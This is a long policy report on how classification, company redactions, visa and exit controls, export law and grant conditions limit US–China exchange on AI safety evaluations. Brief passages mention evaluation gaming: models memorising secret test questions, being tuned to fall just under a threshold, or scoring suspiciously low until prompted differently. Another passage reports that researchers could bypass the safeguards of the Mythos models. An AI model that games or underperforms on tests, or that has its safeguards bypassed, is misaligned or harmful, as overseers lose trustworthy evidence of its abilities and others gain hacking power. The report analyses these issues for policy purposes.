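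Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. Scientists publish most of what they know about viruses, and a private laboratory can run an uplift study without any clearance. The government may classify its own biological evaluations, since weapons of mass destruction are one of the eight categories. But the June order covers only cyber abilities, and CAISI's instructions refer to unclassified work. Biological evaluations are therefore the most likely of the three to become public, although testers often withhold details that could help someone make a weapon.

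### State secrets and divided authority in China

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets is broader than the American rules on classification. It defines state secrets as matters bearing on national security and interests that officials designate through a legal procedure and restrict to certain people for a set time. The subjects it covers include science and technology and anything else the secrecy authorities designate. The definition does not depend on who owns the information, so Chinese officials can in principle reach a private company's research more easily than American officials can. A 2024 revision added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A researcher at a state institute may therefore find it safer to ask permission before discussing an unpublished test with a foreigner, even if nobody has marked it secret. How often officials apply the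 law to AI safety research is unknown.

No single Chinese body does what the NSA does under the June order. The Cyberspace Administration of China controls online content and requires security assessments from developers of large language models. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the Ministry of Public Security polices networks, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. The science ministry funds research. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot give orders to any of the others. The Asia Society finds that technical institutes with testing skill lack authority and do not appear to have the links with security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions.

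Some Chinese work on dangerous AI abilities is public. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers cyber misuse, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and introduces a system for grading risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had published a framework for managing frontier risks two months earlier. Americans can read both documents, but the threshold for a covered frontier model is closed to Chinese researchers. The comparison is uneven, because a general framework is much less sensitive than a test that measures how well a model can break into computers.

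Each side's security agencies make the other side more guarded. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts worry joint evaluations could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. They are particularly wary of white-box testing, in which the tester sees the model's weights and code. Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the model's answers, reveals less but makes promises harder to verify. An NSA-led programme is unlikely to reassure them. Even on the American side, the Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of the government dialogue, so the officials who know most about the new cyber tests may not be there to discuss them.

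### Company secrets

Companies also withhold safety research from each other, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, which METR used to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development.

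A company whose AI speeds up its own research may have less time to notice and fix safety problems. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. Readers can see METR's conclusion but not most of that evidence, so they must largely trust METR's judgement.

No clearance rule or secrecy law required these redactions. Anthropic could publish the evidence, while an official who published the NSA's benchmark could go to prison. Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence also applies to OpenAI as much as to DeepSeek. The missing pages therefore shouldn't be counted as safety exchange that securitization has destroyed. But commercial and government secrecy support each other. A company that believes it is in a race has more reason to hide whatever speeds up research, and a government that believes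 the same is unlikely to press it to publish.

The public still learned more from METR's arrangement than it does from the NSA's, because an outsider saw the evidence and published its own verdict. More such checks may follow, because in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball describes the pledges in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As the title suggests, the accord is self-regulation, and auditors may be free to publish little of what they see.

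### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A case in the first week of December 2026 involved both state and company secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI test whether their unreleased models can break codes. In the months before, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

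The public learned of the discoveries in stages. On Wednesday 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited private disclosures by AI companies but did not explain them. Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call. On the same day the NSA and two other government offices said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On Saturday the AI companies confirmed that they had made the discoveries and that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms, and said that they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

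Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms, and referred to the NSA any questions about who had found the weaknesses and why the details were secret. The NCSC also published advice pointing to its existing timetable for changing to the new methods.

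Whitehouse's account is consistent with the limits of American classification law. Two private companies made the discovery and say they imposed the restrictions on it themselves. Yet one government passed it to another as classified information. A close intelligence ally could therefore learn about a private company's finding before the public did. Nobody has said that Chinese officials received a similar briefing. They could follow the public advice to change algorithms, but had to guess which of their systems were most at risk.

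Outsiders were able to assess a different discovery from the same week because they had the details. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research in which unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers examined the attack and said it was not practical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious a threat the secret discovery posed, and investors sold Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies heavily. Some of that confusion came from poor timing, since people easily mixed up the two findings, but nobody without access to the secret discovery could settle the question by checking the mathematics.

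### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason not to publish. An attacker who knew the method might use it before banks and governments had migrated their systems. The two companies aim to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Software flaws raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In spring 2026 most of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched, so a full account of its abilities would have included instructions for exploiting them.

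Secrecy of this kind gains time, but it is hard to know how much. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third laboratory may find them too. The companies pointed out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

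Keeping test questions secret has a more lasting justification. If developers can see the questions, a model may learn the answers in training and score well without having the ability being tested, or a developer may tune it to fall just below the threshold. The Asia Society adds that the threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. These arguments are much weaker for the rules on who may become a trusted partner. Knowing those rules would not help anyone break into a computer, and the administration did not classify the framework that contains them.

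Classification makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider can validate the decision, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could pass, and no outsider would know that the test was at fault. The agency also benefits when flaws in foreign software go unrepaired, because its spies can use them.

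Secrecy can cause distrust even when the secret work makes people safer. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and government offices, and the NSA helped to evaluate it. IBM would not explain some of its design choices, and critics suspected for years that the agency had planted a weakness. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack on ciphers and found that the IBM cipher resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers, later explained that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and had built the cipher to withstand it. They had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, partly to preserve an American lead in cryptography, so foreign designers of other ciphers lacked that knowledge for about 16 years.

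The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that would keep the tests secret. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the evaluation standards. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These checks could catch errors that the NSA had missed, though they would also cause some delay. They would do little for testers abroad, who would need an intelligence agreement with Washington to see the same evidence.

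## Visas, exit permits and the movement of researchers

Border rules affect whether researchers can meet, in addition to the secrecy rules on what they may tell each other. Meetings matter for evaluation because testers learn much of their skill directly from other people. The United States restricts which Chinese researchers may enter, and China restricts which of its researchers may leave, so a Chinese researcher needs the consent of both governments to visit the United States. Most of the American rules and some of the Chinese ones are public, but only anonymous sources describe the Chinese rules aimed specifically at AI staff.

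### Proclamation 10043

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), issued on 29 May 2020, is the main American rule. It suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers, and applies to Chinese nationals seeking F visas (for students) or J visas (for exchange visitors such as visiting scholars). Undergraduates are exempt.

Applicants fail the test if they are currently funded by a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or if they have ever worked, studied or done research there. The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as China's effort to acquire foreign technology and divert it to its armed forces. What the applicant plans to do in America is not part of the test. An applicant can fail because of where they started a first degree ten years earlier.

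Officials can still admit people whose field would not contribute to military-civil fusion, or whose entry they consider in the national interest. Alignment research might qualify under the first exemption, but the State Department's fact sheet lists AI among the fields of concern. According to Law and Border, an American immigration lawyer's website, the government has published neither the fields it exempts nor the organisations it counts as supporting military-civil fusion. The lawyer thinks those organisations probably include seven universities with long and close ties to the arms industry. *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports visa refusals for students from two of the seven, Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, and from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. A broad reading could cover many more universities,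 since the State Department has said that more than 150 in China, including Tsinghua and Peking, hold credentials for classified military research.

By autumn 2020 the department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation, and in fiscal year 2021 it refused 1,964. The number for the following year is unclear from its statistics. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the proclamation could block 9 to 15% of Chinese graduate students who apply. President Biden kept the proclamation in force, and it has no expiry date.

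The rule can also affect people already studying in the United States. The PIE News, citing Forbes, described a Chinese doctoral student working on AI for transport who had been in the country since 2018. In her fifth year she went home to see her family, and American officials cited the proclamation in refusing her a visa to return. She had to continue remotely and could not complete her doctorate. The American Council on Education understood that such cases were few. Even so, they give other Chinese students a reason to skip conferences outside the United States.

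Whether the proclamation applies depends on the purpose of the trip:

| Purpose | Usual American visa | Does Proclamation 10043 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Conference or workshop | B-1, for business visitors | No |
| Master's or doctoral study | F-1 | Yes |
| Research stay at a university laboratory | J-1 | Yes |
| Job at a company | H-1B, for skilled workers | No |

People outside its scope may still face a Visas Mantis check, in which several agencies review applicants who could gain access to technology with military uses. Law and Border reports that waits have at times exceeded a year, and that one client waited eight years. The resulting visa is valid for a limited period, so frequent travellers may go through the check repeatedly. Researchers seeking jobs face a further obstacle unrelated to China. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B applications for workers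 abroad, and a year later he issued another proclamation on the subject, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2026).

### The 2025 announcement and what followed

In late May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", and would scrutinize all future visa applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. He did not define critical fields. In *Rubio says U.S. will aggressively revoke visas for many Chinese students* (2025), GBH guessed that he meant areas such as semiconductors and aerospace, and noted that a broad definition could affect many of the roughly 280,000 Chinese students in the country. Ma and Binkley (2025), in *Marco Rubio says State Department will start to ‘aggressively’ revoke visas*, reported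 that the State Department had also paused new student visa interviews.

Two weeks later Trump announced the outline of a trade deal and said that Chinese students could keep coming, but gave no details. *Trump now says Chinese students are welcome* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) called this a potential pullback. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students, which angered some of his supporters (Associated Press, in the Washington Times, 2025). It is unclear how many students lost visas because of Rubio's announcement. Visa interviews resumed, but applicants now have to make their social media accounts public, and Chinese applicants in "critical fields" still face extra scrutiny.

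The administration also tried to limit how long students could stay, with a July 2026 rule that would have replaced open-ended stays for F and J visa holders with fixed periods. A federal judge blocked it on 14 September, the day before it was due to start (People's Daily Online's *U.S. judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists* (2026)), and struck it down on 16 November. He objected that a four-year limit would keep foreigners from long courses such as doctorates, according to 中国侨网's *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026). The government has appealed against the September decision. It has also proposed that universities pay $70,000 for each foreign graduate who applies to work in the country for the first time under a student visa, which is how many foreign scientists get their first American job.

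Official figures show a sharp fall in arrivals, and not only from China. Huxiu's article cites American government data showing about 277,000 entries on student visas in August 2026, 28% fewer than two years earlier. The Institute of International Education's annual census counted 254,458 Chinese students in 2025–26, about a third below the 2019–20 peak.

Proclamation 10043 cannot explain most of that decline, because it exempts undergraduates, and the number of Chinese undergraduates roughly halved over those six years. The number of Chinese graduate students fell by only 17%, from about 137,000 to 114,000. Universities blame visa policy, rising costs and stronger recruitment by other countries, according to 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), another Chinese account of the census. Many Chinese students still study relevant subjects. 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026) puts the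 share in mathematics and computing at 23.3%, or about 59,000 people.

### Anonymous reports of Chinese travel controls

In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban them from going, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepSeek staff reportedly began handing over their passports in March 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in 2026, dates this inconsistently, placing it both "earlier this year" and shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The stated reason was that the employees' work could expose them to state or commercial secrets.

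On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that certain founders, researchers and executives in private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer, according to the syndicated text, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily have to wait for permission.

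Bloomberg could not establish how many people the restrictions covered, and the industry ministry and the two companies did not respond to its questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). The Next Web says Bloomberg also reported that other firms were collecting passports, but the syndicated text mentions only travel approval. The report is plausible, because China has long held the passports of senior executives at state firms and limited travel by nuclear scientists and some university researchers. Extending such controls to private companies would be new.

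### Order No. 841 and the rules on technical staff

State Council Order No. 841, by contrast, is published law. China's cabinet announced it on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a translation, gives the articles that matter most to researchers:

- Article 3 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for a trip. Officials may demand documents and electronic data, and whoever writes an invitation letter answers for its accuracy.
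- Article 4 lets officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds. The first is detention for passport fraud or illegal border crossing. The second is unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests. The third is breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.
- Article 5 lets officials bar foreigners for one to five years if they lie in a visa application. It also provides for keeping out people on Chinese sanctions lists.
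- Article 6 requires written notice of an exit ban, with reasons and avenues of appeal. Officials may withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Bans on the first two grounds last from six months to three years. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) points out that bans on the third have no fixed limit.

The order does not create the approval system that Bloomberg described. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, says the order contains no general requirement to seek permission. It also says officials may bar only people who have broken a rule from leaving, and may not bar someone merely for their job or employer. But an older law lets the authorities bar anyone whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests. If Bloomberg's sources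 are right, officials may be relying on that law, or on informal pressure through employers.

China's internet regulator said the order was aimed at people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, objected in its weekly brief that officials can decide someone behaved unlawfully abroad without a court, charges or a defence (HRIC, 2026). The order's wording is narrower than some headlines suggested, but travellers have to trust officials to apply it narrowly.

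Separate rules cover companies that send staff abroad. Order No. 837, on outbound investment, came into force on 1 July 2026 and is the first regulation at its level in that field, according to Chambers' *Quick Review on the State Council's New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). It restricts sending technical personnel abroad, organising people to work in other countries, and giving technical guidance or training across borders. The passage quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* links these restrictions to prohibited exports. China's list of controlled technologies, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, bans the export of some technologies and allows the export of many more under restrictions. A safety researcher's trip would therefore be a problem under this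 provision only if it involved a prohibited technology.

China has meanwhile made it easier for some foreigners to enter. The State Council (2025) created a K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, which has been available since October 2025. A young American evaluator may therefore find it easier to visit Shanghai than a Chinese colleague would to visit California.

### One invitation, two borders

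Suppose Lin, a Chinese citizen with a master's degree from Beihang, tests models for hacking ability at a private AI company in Hangzhou. The organisers of a three-day evaluation workshop in California invite her to speak.

If the researcher's employer holds her passport, as DeepSeek reportedly does with some staff, she first has to ask for it back. A refusal would prevent her from travelling, although legally it is an internal company matter, not an exit ban. The company also has to check her talk against the export rules. Song and Guan warn that conversations, remote access and portable devices could all transfer controlled technology, and they advise firms to record what travelling staff may discuss. If her test method is a restricted technology, she may need a licence to present it.

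If Bloomberg's report is accurate and officials consider Lin strategically important, she also needs government approval. No published rule specifies who decides, how long a decision takes or how she could appeal.

Next she applies for a B-1 visa. Proclamation 10043 does not cover B-1 visas, so her Beihang degree doesn't automatically disqualify her. But US law bars applicants if a consular officer has reason to believe they are coming to export sensitive information illegally, and a Beihang graduate who tests hacking tools is an obvious candidate for a Visas Mantis check. Even without a refusal, a three-month wait could make her miss the workshop.

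A Chinese researcher with an American visa still has to pass both borders. Chinese officers can ask about her trip and inspect her invitation and electronic data. If a ministry has secretly banned her from leaving, she may first find out here. On arrival, an American border officer can turn her away despite the visa. At the workshop, her hosts have to consider whether telling her something counts as a deemed export, meaning the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. When she gets home, Chinese officials could bar her from further travel if they decide she broke the law abroad and harmed national security.

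Longer visits are harder to arrange. For a six-month stay at a university laboratory, she would probably need a J visa, which could be refused because of her degree alone. For a job at an American AI company, she would need a work visa, and Song and Guan advise a legal review whenever technical staff plan to join a foreign competitor. The strictest American test therefore applies to long research stays, where colleagues can pass on far more unwritten skill than at a three-day workshop.

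### Theft, poaching and detention

The United States justifies its visa restrictions as a defense against theft. Proclamation 10043 states that Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect intellectual property, but it gives no examples or numbers. A presidential document in the Federal Register (2025) repeats an FBI warning that foreign rivals exploit universities to steal technical information. Former FBI director Christopher Wray told senators that almost every field office had seen such collection in academic settings.

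Law and Border opposes the proclamation but provides some support for the worry behind it. Its author has seen security checks catch scientists with hidden ties to the Chinese military. But those checks were done on individuals, and they worked without a ban on everyone from a given university. The evidence supports careful screening more than it supports a test that ignores conduct.

Beijing reportedly has several reasons for these measures. According to The Next Web, the 2025 travel advice reflected concern that researchers would leak technical information, that American firms would acquire valuable intellectual property, and that the United States might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links the reported controls to fears that Western companies are luring away engineers. The stated reason for Order No. 841 is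 narrower. According to a question-and-answer text that Webull (2026) published in translation, some people had illegally transferred technology after leaving the country.

The best evidence for the worry about acquisitions is Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, and in April 2026 Beijing demanded that the deal be undone. The Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of its founders from leaving China during the investigation. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by a Japanese trade-control body, describes Order No. 841 as giving such bans a clear legal basis. Manus shows that technology and talent can leave through a sale, but it isn't evidence that they leak at conferences.

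The fear of detention also has a precedent. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the United States' request, and she could not return to China for nearly three years. American recruitment of spies is another concern. Law and Border quotes the journalist Daniel Golden as saying that the United States tries to recruit some Chinese students and professors.

The evidence on poaching is weaker. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure is not specific to Chinese researchers, but most of the period came before the reported travel controls, so the controls cannot explain much of the fall. Some prominent scientists have moved the other way. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for a well-funded institute in Beijing in 2020, after his background had drawn suspicion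 in America. Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China thinks that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

Controls on one side may encourage the other to adopt its own. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that Western countries should not copy China's travel restrictions. But it suggests that governments might ask strategically important researchers trained at public expense to observe cooling-off periods or report their later jobs.

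### Whether safety researchers are among those stopped

The best-documented cases do not include a safety researcher. The doctoral student whom the United States kept out worked on AI for transport, and the Manus founders ran a company that makes AI agents. Reports about DeepSeek and Alibaba mention researchers but not their research topics.

This is only weak evidence that safety researchers can travel freely. Neither government's rules make a general exception for safety work, and an evaluator at DeepSeek may know as much about its unreleased models as the engineers who train them. American refusal statistics do not list applicants' research topics, and they omit researchers who turn down invitations because they expect a refusal. China may keep an exit ban secret even from the person banned, and researchers who need permission to travel again have good reason not to complain to journalists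 about earlier trips.

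## Rules on joint research, exports and publication

No general American law prohibits a computer scientist in California from writing a paper on alignment with a colleague in Shanghai, and neither needs a visa to collaborate. Restrictions begin when the American shares material that will stay unpublished, when the colleague works for an organisation on a government list, or when a federal agency funds the work.

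### What export law leaves alone

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something, so an email or a conversation can be an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, sets out the main exemption under *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish such results and share them widely, and if the team has accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

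The exemption starts before publication, because a neighbouring clause in the 2018 Code of Federal Regulations also exempts material that authors send to foreign co-authors, reviewers and the organisers of open conferences with the aim of publishing it. But the exemption covers only the results of the research. If a company lends the project controlled technology, that loan may still need a licence. A result also falls under the regulations once the team or its employer decides to keep it private.

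A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check that it does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. A company that can veto a paper because it might help a competitor has more control than the exemption allows. A university professor will therefore usually qualify, while a safety team inside a frontier AI company may not qualify until managers clear the paper.

Most ordinary software covered by the regulations is on no control list and can go to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on a restricted list or the use is military. The control lists include some things evaluators handle, such as certain hacking tools and methods for producing dangerous pathogens. They no longer have a category for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau removed it on 19 November 2026, along with most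 of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing. The same measure restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies, which could make it harder for a Chinese firm's safety team to rent machines abroad for a large test.

Deemed exports happen inside the United States, but the Bureau of Industry and Security treats each one as going to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A Chinese citizen who later settled permanently in Canada therefore counts as Canadian, and one with an American green card does not count as foreign. The rule covers technology and human-readable source code, but not the object code that computers run. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that chip makers, defence contractors and universities have been subject to the rule for decades. A wilful breach of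 the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why university lawyers are cautious.

### A paper, a test suite and a video call

Suppose Ruth, an American evaluator, has written a test of whether a model can help plan a cyberattack. Her colleague Wei works at a Chinese university that is not on any American list.

Ruth and Wei first write a paper about the test and post it online. Ruth needs no licence for the paper, the drafts or the conference talk. She would not need one even if Wei worked for an organisation on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that the list's licensing rules cannot apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research.

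Wei then asks for the test suite, which has 500 questions and the code that scores the answers. If Ruth developed it in open research and plans to publish it, she can send it now. Evaluators often have good reason to keep their questions secret, but once Ruth decides to do that, the suite loses the exemption and the export rules apply. She can probably still send it to Wei, since ordinary questions aren't on any control list. If the suite contains software for building attack tools, she may need a licence. The cyber rules make an exception for reporting vulnerabilities, so she can tell a Chinese company about a flaw the test reveals in its product.

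Wei runs the test and gets suspiciously low scores. Ruth watches him work on a video call and tells him how to prompt the model so that it shows its full ability. Spoken advice can be an export, just as a file can. Ruth is free to repeat anything already public, or anything from open research that she intends to publish, but the export rules apply if she explains a company's confidential method. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes a similar distinction in an example from biology. Showing a foreign colleague how to grow a pathogen needs no licence if the technique is public and the research is intended for publication, but it may need one if the work is sensitive biodefence research with restrictions on what the team can publish.

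| What Ruth shares | Wei at an unlisted university | Wei at a listed institute |
|---|---|---|
| Paper meant for publication | No licence | No licence |
| Test suite she will keep private | Usually no licence, unless it contains controlled material | Licence needed |
| Live help based on public knowledge | No licence | No licence |
| Live help that reveals a confidential method | Depends on the method | Licence needed |

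The video call is the hardest case to manage because a lawyer can review a paper before it goes out, but not Ruth's answer to an unexpected question from Wei. The safest advice is to discuss only published work, but that excludes much of the unwritten skill that made the call worth having.

### Eighteen days when access was an export

Black-box testing needs only remote access to a model. For years the bureau held that using software remotely, without receiving any technology or source code, was not an export, and it said so in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014.

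On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

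The restrictions ended on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick attributed their withdrawal to his department's assessment of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say that the department had lacked the power to impose the restrictions.

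It is doubtful that Commerce had that power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a user who types a question and reads a reply never receives the model's technology. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies, a method called distillation. The essay responds that a determined engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that authority.

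The letter was aimed at hacking, not safety exchange, but for those 18 days its wording required a licence before a British or Japanese state tester could query either model. Lutnick imposed this requirement through a confidential letter to one company, without public notice or a vote, and another Commerce secretary could try the same against a different model.

### The Beijing Academy on the Entity List

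The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. On 25 March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The notice does not name a model, a chip or a military customer. Anyone sending BAAI an item covered by the export rules now needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. The restriction also covers some foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

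BAAI had also been one of the main Chinese hosts for safety exchange. Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the AI safety forum of its June 2023 conference. In March 2024 it co-hosted the Beijing session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a set of red lines for AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, records that BAAI researchers helped launch a national safety network in February 2025. The network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), represents Chinese institutions in safety exchanges abroad. BAAI was listed about six weeks after the launch.

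The academy objected strongly. It described itself as a private non-profit research institution, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also said that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international safety dialogues, Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. This defence does not answer the accusation, because an institute can publish openly, host safety meetings and also build models for the army. But without published evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the military work was substantial.

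Americans may still meet BAAI's researchers, read their papers and write papers with them, because the list restricts only what Americans send to BAAI. They lose the private exchanges in the second and fourth rows of the table. They probably also lose some permitted exchanges, since a university's compliance office may find it simpler to advise against any contact with a listed organization.

Commerce has used the list less since then. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports 143 additions worldwide in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. A rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but the government suspended it during trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for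 Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule takes effect, an American who wants to share a private test with a Chinese start-up will have to find out who owns the start-up.

### The science agreement and conditions on research money

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China science and technology agreement in 1979, and for decades it covered joint work by government agencies on subjects such as influenza and air quality. It lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and added terms on data sharing and the safety of researchers. The State Department said the renewed agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies.

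The agreement does not seem to cover AI safety research. The White House's February 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes, under AI, methods for assessing AI systems and technologies for improving AI safety. If officials go by that list, the agreement would not cover a government scientist who wants to test a model jointly with a Chinese state laboratory. This makes little difference to university professors, who never needed the agreement to work with Chinese colleagues.

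Congress has more influence over professors through their grants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes from federally funded research projects. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 restricts Pentagon funding of fundamental research done with foreign universities on a Pentagon watch list, although the department can waive the restriction.

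The SAFE Research Act, a bill from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, would go much further. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who had worked with certain Chinese institutions in the previous five years, including by co-writing papers. The House included the bill in its version of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed in January 2025 to forbid Americans to do any AI research with Chinese organisations. His bill did not get out of committee that year.

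A bill with a five-year look-back can deter joint research even if it fails, because a young researcher who starts a joint paper now has to guess how Congress will view it when she applies for grants years later. Legislators can also press universities to end partnerships without passing a law. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a partnership of about twenty years, after Moolenaar pressed it to.

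### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Congress already imposes a ban of this kind on NASA. Since 2011, the law that funds the agency has included a clause named after Representative Frank Wolf. The clause bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

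In 2013 the organisers of a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese applicants, including some who worked at American universities. Officials were afraid of breaking the law and applied it more broadly than it required. Several leading American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf then wrote to NASA that his clause covered bilateral work, not a conference with many nationalities, and the agency reversed the decision.

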